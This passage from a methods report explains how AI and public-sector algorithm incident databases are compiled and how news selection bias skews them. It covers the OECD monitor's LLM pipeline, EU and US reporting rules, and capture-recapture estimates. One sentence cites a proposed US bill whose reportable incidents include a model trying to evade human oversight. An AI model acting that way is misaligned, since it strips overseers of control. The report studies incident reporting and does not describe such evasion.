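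They also used the short accounts to choose which cases to study in depth. They took four each from fraud detection, child welfare and policing, which made coverage very uneven. This included four of the five child protection systems on the list but only four of the 32 in justice. Only one of those four justice cases, New Zealand police's brief interest in Clearview, was about facial recognition.

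For each of the 12 case studies, the team approached administrators, lawyers, politicians, campaigners and community activists. They held 23 interviews, slightly under two per case. They wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages on each case, then condensed it into a summary under fixed headings, such as how the system worked, why it stopped and what might happen next. This is a lot of work for a small team, but interviews are often the only way to learn why an agency dropped a system without explanation.

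The weakness of this design is that nobody could repeat it exactly, because the methods section does not list the keywords or say how many experts the team asked and how many replied. A team with different contacts would get a different list. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks seven people from Canadian organisations and nobody from an organisation in southern or eastern Europe, which roughly indicates where tips were likely to come from. Redden and colleagues recognise that the list may be incomplete, and say they partly wanted to see what the public could easily access.

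A compiler can make this approach easier to check by logging each expert's country and field, the date and wording of the question, and the cases they named, with a code in place of the name for experts who want privacy. It also helps to ask everyone the same question, and to ask each person who else to contact until new people mostly name cases already on the list. The compiler has then probably exhausted one network, so it makes sense to start again with someone outside it, such as a retired auditor or a welfare rights adviser.

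### Sorting the news by machine

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD calls an "automated media discourse monitor", draws its cases from press coverage and does no interviewing. The news service Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event", and the monitor's software selects events for the database. The OECD replaced the selection method in November 2024.

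The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old method, in which software examined one sentence at a time. The software first picked out named things, such as companies, products and people. A classifier built on RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, then estimated the probability that a given pair of them was involved in an AI incident. In a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old, the pairs include Tesla with Autopilot, and Autopilot with the victim. This method probably worked badly for government cases. For example, a sentence saying that hundreds of families lost benefits through a computer error contains no company, product or named victim to pair.

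Event Registry trained the classifier on 766 incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents, then tested it on another 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents. In the test, 89 per cent of the examples it flagged were incidents (its precision), and it caught 90 per cent of the incidents (its recall). These figures are a poor guide to its performance on the daily news, because nearly three-quarters of the test examples were incidents, whereas very few news stories are. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents. Event Registry had deliberately picked difficult ones, so the error rate on ordinary stories should have been much lower. But suppose that ten stories in every thousand describe an incident and the classifier wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the others. It would find nine real incidents and add about ten false ones, so more than half of its list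 would be wrong.

Since November 2024 the monitor has used OpenAI's language models in a daily run, which the OECD describes as follows.

1. The software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
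3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article in the event, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the event is dropped.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
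5. The software compares the new summary with existing ones and finds the ten most similar. o3-mini then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them or needs its own entry.

Reading whole articles in step 3 is clearly better than judging single sentences, because an article may not mention the harm until late in the text. But it can't recover an event that GPT-4o mini has already rejected based on a summary. The OECD's description of the method gives no error rates for the new models, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The description also gives two different figures for the output, around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

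The OECD's monitor generates each entry's summary and fields when it adds the entry. If a court finds two years later that a wrongful arrest had a different cause, the entry may still give the original one. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission form, which would help with government cases in particular.

The 2024 change also altered what counted as AI. The old note counted a system as AI whenever an algorithm took over part of a decision, and gave simple statistical credit scoring as an example. Robodebt would easily have qualified under that definition, but it may not under the current one, which requires a system to infer its outputs. The OECD has been relabelling older entries with the new method, so anyone comparing years should first check whether the relabelling is finished.

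A small project can use a language model to screen articles in much the same way, as long as the log records the model's version, its instructions and the date. Someone should also read a random sample of the rejected articles. If the model rejected 10,000 articles and four in a sample of 200 describe real cases, about 200 of the rejected articles probably do. Even if several cover the same case, that is too many to ignore.

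### Merging lists

Compilers who draw on several databases have to recognise the same event when it appears under different names. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Mistakes in the OECD's automatic sorting could therefore affect up to 86 per cent of the collection, although two team members later coded the incidents by hand.

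To be included, an incident had to involve AI materially and affect at least one person under 18, and the report had to contain enough detail to code a type of harm and a type of failure. The team excluded speculation and duplicates, but the paper does not explain how they identified duplicates or how many they removed. This matters because the sources record dates differently. The OECD entries have a full date, while the AIAAIC and AIID entries have only a year, except for one AIAAIC entry that has a range of years. The year can be that of the event or the first report, so one event could have two different years.

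Records of the same incident can be hard to match across databases. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. One database might file this under the school, another under the company that made the detector and a third under the police. The titles might have no words in common except "AI", so a computer comparing them could easily miss the match, or could pair the case with a false alarm at a different school.

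A collection of 1,331 records has 885,115 possible pairs, too many to check by eye. The usual solution is to compare only records that share some basic feature, such as the same country and dates within a year of each other. The strongest clue is a link to the same article, followed by the place, the deployer and the system's purpose. A person then decides whether each likely pair describes the same event, different events in the same deployment, or unrelated events. Jiao and colleagues did not record countries, so anyone rechecking their collection for duplicates would have to start from the links and summaries.

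When two records match, the compiler should combine them and keep both identification numbers. Deleting one would hide the fact that two databases found the same case separately, and perhaps independently. Each of the 1,331 incidents counts towards only one repository, so the totals do not show how much the three overlap. Jiao and colleagues warn that the repositories may still record related events separately, and that their figures count reported incidents rather than distinct failures.

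Pooling databases also does little to widen the range of sources. Jiao and colleagues also considered regulators' announcements and court filings, but every incident in their final collection came from one of the three repositories. They point out that no mandatory channel exists for reporting AI incidents involving children.

### Why official reporting adds little so far

A legal duty to report failures could in principle replace much of this searching. The most developed is in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system or market it as their own, to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in welfare, policing, migration and education. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives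 the duty's aims as an early warning system for regulators and clear accountability for providers.

The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The final deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and take corrective action. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission.

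Very little of this applies to government systems yet. Article 73 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their operators' duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for most public-sector uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then it is hard to see which incidents a provider would have to report. A system already in use when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a fraud model in 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for about three years before the reporting duty applies.

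*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes them to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had still not appointed their authorities in the summer of 2026, and that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

Even when reports start to arrive, they may not help compilers much. Article 73 does not require authorities to publish them, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover information that the authorities obtain. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like robodebt could run for years without producing a report. Compilers can reasonably hope for official statistics, and perhaps the chance to request individual reports under national freedom of information laws.

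In the United States, state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, target different incidents from the ones this database collects. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and requires them to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A county whose statistical model for scoring benefit claims led to a wrongful fraud accusation would not have to report it, because the county is not a frontier developer and the accusation is not a critical safety incident. The law might cover a catastrophe involving a chatbot that an agency uses, but the chatbot's developer, not the agency, would report it.

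On 18 June 2026, Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, a bill in the U.S. Congress that proposes a broader scheme. It went to the House science committee, whose summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary reporting programme and a national database under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. A similar bill got through committee in September 2024, five days after its introduction, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) page lists no action after that.

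Another 2026 proposal in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers of AI models to report dangerous incidents. According to PYMNTS, they would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight. The bill would not require government agencies that use AI to report incidents.

McGregor wrote in June 2026 that he had always expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them with AIID, but that after eight years this had not happened in the way he had hoped. He says companies hold back because they fear lawsuits. He advises them to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might well make products safer, but it would give outside compilers no records to use.

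McGregor thinks governments hesitate to collect reports of AI harm for political reasons. Collecting reports of security flaws is uncontroversial because the public and the software industry both benefit, but reports of harm give people grounds to sue powerful companies. He points to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to gather and publish data on product hazards was hard to win and remains contested. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly, and add other harms once they have the staff and systems to do it.

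This is realistic about what legislatures will pass, but it would add little to the public-sector record, since neither robodebt nor MiDAS was hacked. McGregor also discusses governments mainly as collectors of other people's incidents. But an agency that runs a faulty benefits system has the same reason as a company to avoid writing the fault down, because claimants can sue it, as they did in Australia and Michigan.

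## How news coverage shapes the list

Agencies seldom report their own failures, so compilers learn of most cases from journalists, who cover some kinds of failure much more than others. An event's inclusion probability, the chance that it gets into the database if it happened, therefore depends on the kind of failure. The resulting distortion is called selection bias. A database that misses nine events in ten can still give a fair picture if it misses every kind of failure at the same rate.

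### Six filters

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, describes how incidents reach a database as a funnel with six filters. The table applies the filters to two invented cases. In one, a city's chatbot gives absurd legal advice and the answer goes viral. In the other, a benefits formula underpays some claimants by a few pounds a week.

| Filter | The chatbot's answer | The benefits formula |
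|---|---|---|
| Detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it | Any user can see that the answer is wrong | Claimants see what they got, but not what they should have got |
| Attribution: someone recognises the system as the cause | The chatbot's name is on the screenshot | Claimants assume that a caseworker or the law set the amount |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Thousands of people share the screenshot | The agency's files list the payments, but nothing marks them as wrong |
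| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | Reporters ask the city for a comment | A welfare adviser may spot a pattern, but the agency has reason to keep quiet |
| Capture: the database's editors or software find the report | Dozens of articles mention AI in the headline | One local article mentions a "calculation error" |
| Scope: the event fits the database's definition | A chatbot is plainly AI | A hand-written formula may not count |

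Each filter's pass rate is the share of events reaching it that get through. Multiplying the six rates gives the inclusion probability. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures here are illustrative. If each filter passes 80 per cent of chatbot errors, 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent, reach the database. If each passes 50 per cent of underpayments, 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6 per cent, do. A chatbot error is then 1.6 times as likely as an underpayment to pass each filter, and about 17 times as likely to pass all six.

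Suppose a country had 100 errors like the chatbot's and 1,000 like the formula's. The database would contain about 26 of the chatbot errors and 16 of the formula errors. A reader would conclude that chatbots were the bigger problem, although the formulas had failed ten times as often.

Compilers mostly control the last two filters, through how they search and what they accept. Even with a perfect search and the broadest definition, the database would include only about 6 per cent of underpayments, up from 1.6 per cent, because the rest would never have produced a report.

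Less conspicuous errors are sometimes reported. Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, counted the wages a claimant received in each monthly assessment period. If payday fell near the end of a period, the formula could count two months' wages in one month and none in the next, and the claimant could lose money over the year. Four single mothers challenged this in court, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's failure to fix the problem was irrational. The claimants could see their payments swing from month to month, a clue they would not have had if the formula had been wrong by the same amount every month.

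Which incidents get recorded also depends on what a small number of people read. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID), an average of about 40 each. Correspondence with contributors suggests that most submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or machine translation.

### Why organisations appear to abandon systems

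Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems, using public records and insiders' accounts. In October 2025 they searched the AIAAIC repository for entries whose "response" field contained one of 13 terms, such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". Of 2,109 entries, 143 matched. They excluded 52 of these because the case did not involve an AI system or the organisation had not abandoned it. Malta's government, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. This left 91 abandoned systems, about 4 per cent of the repository.

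More than a third of the matches were therefore wrong, which is tolerable when someone reads them all. Missed cases are harder to deal with. The 13 search terms did not include "banned", "discontinued" or "ended", and the search did not return the other 1,966 entries, so the repository may well contain more than 91 abandoned systems.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, to find projects that never made the news. They recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn and Slack. The 28 eligible people who completed the survey described 12 abandoned projects in total. A project from either the news or the survey could have more than one reason for being abandoned.

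| | AIAAIC (91 systems) | Survey (12 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped at or after deployment** | 77 (85%) | 1 |
| **Reasons** | | |
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 |
| Objections or advice from people outside or inside the organisation | 48 (53%) | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 38 (42%) | 1 |
| Technical and other development problems | 26 (29%) | 11 |
| Lack of money, staff, computing power or time | 4 (4%) | 6 |
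| Organisational priorities | 3 (3%) | 8 |

The survey column leaves out five projects that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. The paper's summary table includes them, and its AIAAIC counts differ somewhat from those in the text. For example, it lists 10 cases with organisational reasons, while the text gives 3. These differences are too small to remove the contrast between the public record and the survey. Nearly nine in ten abandoned systems in the public record raised ethical concerns, compared with only a quarter of the projects insiders described in the survey. Hardly any systems in the public record ran short of resources, but half of the insiders' projects did.

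Twelve projects are far too few to estimate how common each reason is. The respondents volunteered and chose which projects to describe. Few of the projects clearly belonged to governments, and two were tools for software engineers. The one project that had reached deployment was a chatbot for people applying to a public assistance programme. Its respondent said the organisation might return to it if staff had more time. Two others stopped during retraining, which can happen before or after a system goes into use.

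The contrast has two possible explanations. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004), a review of sociological research that uses newspapers to study protests, distinguishes selection bias, which affects which events newspapers cover, from description bias, which is inaccuracy in how they describe those events. Here, selection bias would mean that journalists hear about a system that discriminates in use but not about one that an agency drops because the data is poor. Description bias would mean that journalists cover both but leave the budget out of the story.

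Chappidi and Singh illustrate the second problem with Alpaca, a language model that Stanford University took offline. Critics had objected to its misinformation, but the university's public statement cited the cost of keeping it running. Chappidi and Singh could compare the two explanations because the university had published its own. In Italy, an official audit gave outsiders similar information about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, describing it as "a bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented system". Without the audit, they might have known only that teachers were angry.

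The list of 61 cancelled government systems has a similar gap. Only three were stopped during development or investigation, before any pilot. The survey suggests that outsiders rarely hear about such early cancellations, although they may also be rare. News reports are better evidence of public objections to a system than of an agency's reasons for dropping it.

### Two counts of harm to workers

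In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) took data from two incident databases on 1 August 2024 to see how AI was affecting workers. The OECD's monitor yielded 600 incidents and AIID yielded 57. The two searches followed very different rules, so the gap does not show that AIID missed nine cases in ten.

| | OECD monitor | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 600 | 57 |
| Countries | United States only | All |
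| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | Everything in the database |
| Who decided that a case involved workers | The monitor's software | Ledford, after a keyword search |
| Harms that had not yet happened | Included | Excluded |

The monitor's software had marked 35 per cent of the 600 as future threats, and removing those leaves about 390. The software also applied the label "workers" loosely, including to engineers under pressure to build AI. In AIID, Ledford searched the news reports behind all 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The terms matched 127 incidents, and Ledford kept fewer than half after reading the reports. If a reader had rejected the OECD's entries at the same rate, about 270 of the 600 would remain. This rough guess suggests that the difference in rules explains much of the gap.

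The limits on country and period, by contrast, kept the OECD's figure down. The monitor may have found more American cases because its software scans far more news than AIID's contributors read. But it also creates several entries from one story. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot was linked to suicide or self-harm, they got 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The count of labour stories may not fall that much, but if even half of the remaining 270 were duplicates or general articles, the OECD's lead would be modest.

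Earl and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison. One of the protest studies they reviewed included public parties, outdoor concerts and individuals handing out leaflets. Newspapers ignored many of these events, but that is little evidence of how they cover protests. In another study, on political violence and coups in 30 African countries, the researchers expected serious selection bias. After they accounted for differences in how their sources coded events, the remaining bias did not affect their results. Anyone comparing two databases should therefore apply one definition to both before blaming the press for the difference.

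Ledford's definition also excludes the administration of unemployment and other benefits from the 57, on the grounds that it happens outside the workplace. Under this rule, MiDAS, which wrongly accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud, would not count as a harm to workers, and a reader could not tell this from the total alone.

Some of the bias that Ledford describes comes from the news. In the OECD's monitor, cases involving workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage to AI's use of actors' likenesses and writers' work. The monitor didn't have nearly as many stories from sectors whose workers are less famous. A compiler who reads only one article per case could also easily miss that the case involved workers. The 127 AIID incidents that matched Ledford's terms had 1,183 news reports between them, but only 266 of those reports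 contained any of the terms.

### What journalists choose to cover

Research on protests shows which events reach the news. Earl and colleagues list findings that newspapers are more likely to cover a protest if it is large, violent or close to the newsroom, or if police or counter-demonstrators are there. A news agency office in the city or a reporter who regularly covers protests can also make coverage more likely, and loudspeakers seem to as well. Coverage also increases when an event fits an issue that people already care about, for instance because legislators are debating it.

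Most of these have a rough equivalent in automated government. A wrongful arrest is more dramatic than a delayed payment, and a system in a capital city has more reporters nearby. Public concern probably partly explains why Dutch cases are so prominent. After the childcare benefits scandal, journalists in the Netherlands had good reason to look for other welfare algorithms, and they found some. A country with equally bad systems but no initial scandal might have far fewer recorded failures.

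*All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) measured how much researchers miss by relying on a few prominent newspapers. It compared the civil disorders reported by newspapers across the United States in 1968 and 1969 with those reported by the New York Times and the Washington Post. The two national papers together covered fewer than half, and which ones they covered depended on how intense a disorder was, how far away it happened and how large the city was. Their share of all disorders must be even lower if some appeared in no newspaper.

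Other studies that Earl and colleagues reviewed found that newspapers covered nearly half of all protests in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, but far fewer in Washington and Minsk. Earl and colleagues point out that these rates do not measure bias. A representative sample of 5 per cent of protests gives a more accurate picture than a sample of half of them that consists of the violent ones.

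These rates probably overstate the share of algorithm failures that the press reports. Protesters want people to notice them, so a protest passes the first two filters almost automatically. Researchers can also check newspaper coverage of protests against police permits and logs. Agencies rarely want anyone to notice a faulty fraud model, and the people it flags may never learn that it exists. Researchers also have no independent list of such failures against which to measure press coverage.

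Computing has had this problem for decades. In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked what an empirical study of fatal accidents involving computers would require. Before turning to the data, he discussed what to count as a death, as accidental, as a computer and as related. His conclusions included a section on the need for systematic data collection. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety from the International Labour Organization, states that most failures of computers that control industrial machines injure nobody, and that the public hears about a failure only if it is of general interest.

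Deaths are relatively easy to count because someone normally records them and asks about the cause, but there is no comparable record of wrongly reduced benefits. If researchers struggled to collect the fatal cases systematically, a list of financial and administrative harms is likely to be much less complete.

### How coverage changes over time

Air crashes are a good test of whether news coverage follows the number of events, because official records give the number of crashes. Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, searched the four largest Dutch national newspapers from 1991 to 2015 and found 9,443 articles about air crashes among nearly 3.5 million. The yearly number of crashes fell, but the share of articles about them rose. The researchers did not calculate articles per crash, but these trends imply that the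 average crash received a growing share of the news.

The destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 may explain much of the Dutch increase. A missile shot the plane down in July 2014 after it left Amsterdam with mostly Dutch passengers on board. Van der Meer and colleagues used software to group the articles by vocabulary, and about 91 per cent of those from 2011 to 2015 fell into a group they called "political conflict", with words such as "rebels", "army" and "tribunal". These words fit coverage of MH17 much better than coverage of ordinary accidents. One exceptional case can therefore dominate several years of a record drawn from the news.

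Evidence from the United States is similar. In a later study, *Do news media kill?* (2022), van der Meer and colleagues examined US coverage from 1996 to 2017 and found that air and road accidents both became more prominent in the news, regardless of the real trend in accidents. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), Kolomiiets summarises the study's aviation result as a rise in news attention per fatal accident while accidents became less frequent. Kolomiiets adds that lists compiled by volunteers partly from press reports therefore contain too many of the most newsworthy events.

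An algorithm failure in 2016 and an identical one in 2026 may likewise have had very different chances of reaching a database, which matters for any claim that incidents are rising. It is unclear whether the chance has gone up or down. More reporters now cover AI, so they will probably notice errors that nobody would have written about ten years ago. But reporters also lose interest in what has become common. When lawyers first filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented, it made international news. Few newspapers would send a reporter to cover the thousandth example, so a type of failure could disappear from the list because it had become routine.

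Journalists also change how they describe events over time. In the Dutch study, about 96 per cent of the articles from the 1990s were in a group about technical safety, while the largest group in the following decade was about victims. If coverage of algorithms changed in the same way, later cases would have more detail about the people harmed and less about what went wrong in the software. The grouping was automatic and the researchers chose the labels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

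### Language and country

Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news tend to over-represent dramatic events reported in English. As an example of a case unlikely to be included, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but thinly spread. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. A municipal system for ranking housing applicants could go unrecorded in the same way.

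Wikipedia has a similar bias even for air crashes, which are much easier to notice than algorithm failures. *Dynamics and biases of online attention* (2016) examined how the English and Spanish editions cover them. For crashes that happened before Wikipedia existed, editors' attention depended on the airline's region, and the English edition covered North American airlines sooner. The region affected readers' attention only for crashes with many deaths. The compilers of AI databases are also volunteers or small teams who depend on what they can read.

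Compilers who search only in English can find a case late or miss it entirely. Dutch journalists were reporting on the childcare benefits scandal from 2018 or earlier, but much of the English-language press took it up only when the government resigned over it in January 2021. An English-only search could have missed the scandal for more than two years, and the compiler might then have dated it to the resignation. Smaller scandals may never be reported in English.

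Machine translation has made this easier to fix, but translating a query is not enough because officials and reporters in each country have their own names for these systems. Local scandals also often have nicknames that a literal translation would not produce. It is better to ask a local journalist or welfare lawyer which words people use. The case record should also give the language of the earliest report. If nearly every German case on the list has an English article, the search has probably found only the German cases that foreigners noticed.

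Countries with few investigative journalists, weak freedom-of-information laws or a censored press will have few cases in the database, however many failures occur there. Translation can't fill this gap, because the missing cases were never reported in any language. A map of cases by country therefore partly shows where the press is free and well funded.

### What official records leave out

Official records also have gaps. Aviation has perhaps the strictest rules of any industry, since countries must investigate accidents on their territory and publish a final report. Yet Kolomiiets cites a finding that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had one. The rest may still appear in other records, but without a published investigation to learn from. The records are also unevenly spread across sources. Kolomiiets combined aviation records from 128 sources, and four sets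 of files from the US National Transportation Safety Board supplied about 61 per cent of them.

Earl and colleagues defend newspaper data partly because police records of protests are often incomplete or unavailable, and because newspapers are the only source for many historical questions. They add that criminologists study crime figures even though many victims never go to the police, and that survey researchers accept that many people will not respond. They advise against both using newspaper data without examining it and condemning all of it.

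The argument for using news coverage is stronger for automated government than for protests, because the institution that keeps the records is often the one at fault. The press also exposed many of the 61 cancelled systems. A list based only on what agencies and companies admit would be shorter and probably more misleading, since they choose what to admit.

Earl and colleagues conclude that newspapers usually get the basic facts of a protest right when they include them, and more often leave facts out than report them wrongly. In a database built from news, an empty field often means that no reporter asked. Journalists' impressions and details supplied by someone with a stake in the story are less reliable. A compiler can therefore reasonably trust the name of the agency and the date a system stopped, but should look for a second source on why it stopped.

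Even a skewed list can prove that a kind of failure happens, since one well-documented case is enough to show, for example, that income averaging can create false debts. Mengesha and colleagues also treat databases as a reasonable lower bound on most harms, even when some incidents are counted twice. This is sensible if the true number is far larger than the count, as it probably is for underpayments. It is less sensible for rare events that every newspaper covers, because duplicates could push the count above the true number. Neither a single case nor a lower bound can show what share of failures involve the police, or whether bias is a more common fault than bad data.

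Compilers can at least make the bias visible by recording who first noticed each problem, who first made it public, and in what language. These fields take a few minutes to fill in while the sources are open, and they are much harder to reconstruct later. Compilers can then compare cases found by auditors with cases found by reporters before trying to correct for missing ones. Auditors have biases too, but they don't need a dramatic story to start work. If their cases mostly involve miscalculated payments while reporters' cases mostly involve facial recognition, the press is probably missing many payment errors.

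## Estimating what is missing and finding a denominator

The number of cases in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × inclusion probability

A count gives only the product of several factors, not their separate values. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a database records 10 wrongful benefit decisions in one year and 20 in the next. That increase could happen in at least four ways.

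| | Automated decisions | Harmful decisions per 1,000 | Share of those that reach the database | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| Next year, if agencies automate twice as much | 200,000 | 2 | 5% | 20 |
| Next year, if the systems get worse | 100,000 | 4 | 5% | 20 |
| Next year, if reporters look harder | 100,000 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| Next year, if use quadruples but the systems improve | 400,000 | 1 | 5% | 20 |

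In the last row, each decision is half as likely to do harm as before, but a chart of recorded cases would look the same as if the systems had become twice as dangerous.

The harm rate has two parts. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure harms someone, then multiplies both by the severity of the harm. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 claimants. If caseworkers at one agency catch 45 of those errors and caseworkers at another catch 10, the same model harms 5 claimants per 1,000 at the first agency and 40 at the second.

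Self-driving cars offer a rare test of how closely recorded cases follow real ones, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's monthly collision reports with incidents in AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. AIID was also a poor guide to when collisions rose or fell, since the correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation either.

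Part of the mismatch comes from definitions. The state counts minor scrapes, and AIID's series seems to include Tesla crashes and a few incidents outside California that the state's reports would not cover. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping that a news-based count will at least show the direction of change. Self-driving cars get more press attention than benefit formulas, so news-based counts of public-sector failures are unlikely to be more reliable.

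### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two lists of cases. If one list has n₁ cases, the other has n₂, and m cases are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one compiler finds 60 cases in newspapers, another finds 45 in court and audit records, and 15 cases are on both lists. The newspaper search found 15 of the other compiler's 45 cases, or a third. If it also found a third of all cases, there are 180 in total. The combined list has 60 + 45 − 15 = 90 cases, so on this estimate half are missing.

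The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when it is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 46) / 16 − 1 ≈ 174

With only 15 shared cases, the estimate of 174 has a wide margin of error from chance alone. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 117 to 232.

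The range is also valid only if the method's conditions hold. Both lists must cover the same country, period and kind of case, and the compilers must recognise every case that appears on both. A case's presence on one list must also not change its chance of being on the other. News-based lists usually break this last condition. If the true total is 180 but both compilers read the same newspapers, their lists might share 30 cases instead of 15. The formula would then give 60 × 45 / 30 = 90. The combined list would hold 75 cases, so the compilers would think they had missed 15 when they had missed 105.

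Compilers who never read the same article can have this problem too, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. In the earlier example, a database caught about 26 of a country's 100 chatbot errors and 16 of its 1,000 benefit-formula errors. Two compilers working independently at those rates would each find about 42 cases. About seven would be on both lists, nearly all of them chatbot errors, and the estimated total would be about 250 instead of 1,100. Estimating each kind separately fixes the chatbot figure, but the two lists would probably have no benefit-formula errors in common, leaving little basis for estimating how many of those there are.

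Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the compilers fail to notice that two records describe the same case, m is too small and N too large. When Kolomiiets merged aviation records, better matching raised the number of occurrences with more than one source by 42 per cent, from 7,558 to 10,757, without adding any records. A similar improvement in the invented example would raise the overlap from 15 to 21 and cut the estimate from 180 to about 129. The estimate is also too high if compilers avoid each other's cases, for instance because a volunteer sees no point in submitting a case that another database already has.

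### What a third list adds

A third list from a different kind of source can expose the problem. The two compilers who share newspapers have lists of 60 and 45 cases, with 30 cases on both. Suppose auditors who picked agencies at random found 36 cases, 12 of them on the longer newspaper list and 9 on the shorter one. Pairing the auditors' list with either newspaper list gives an estimated total of 180 cases (60 × 36 / 12, or 45 × 36 / 9), while pairing the newspaper lists with each other gives 90 (60 × 45 / 30). The difference suggests that the newspaper lists overlap more than independent lists would.

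Statisticians usually analyse all three lists together. They sort the known cases into seven groups by which lists each case is on, then use a model of those seven counts to estimate an eighth, the number of cases on no list. The model can allow for two lists that tend to overlap, but it cannot detect a kind of failure that all three lists miss. Real auditors also seldom choose agencies at random. Nearly all the cancellations that Redden and colleagues linked to government reviews also had critical press coverage, so a list of audit cases may depend on the news more than it seems to.

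Medical researchers have used two-list methods to correct comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who were not, a ratio of 1.5. After correction, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio rose to about 1.7 because the records had missed a larger share of cases among those who went. The estimates also varied with the choice of model, and six models gave totals from 40 to 53 cases among those sent to the Gulf.

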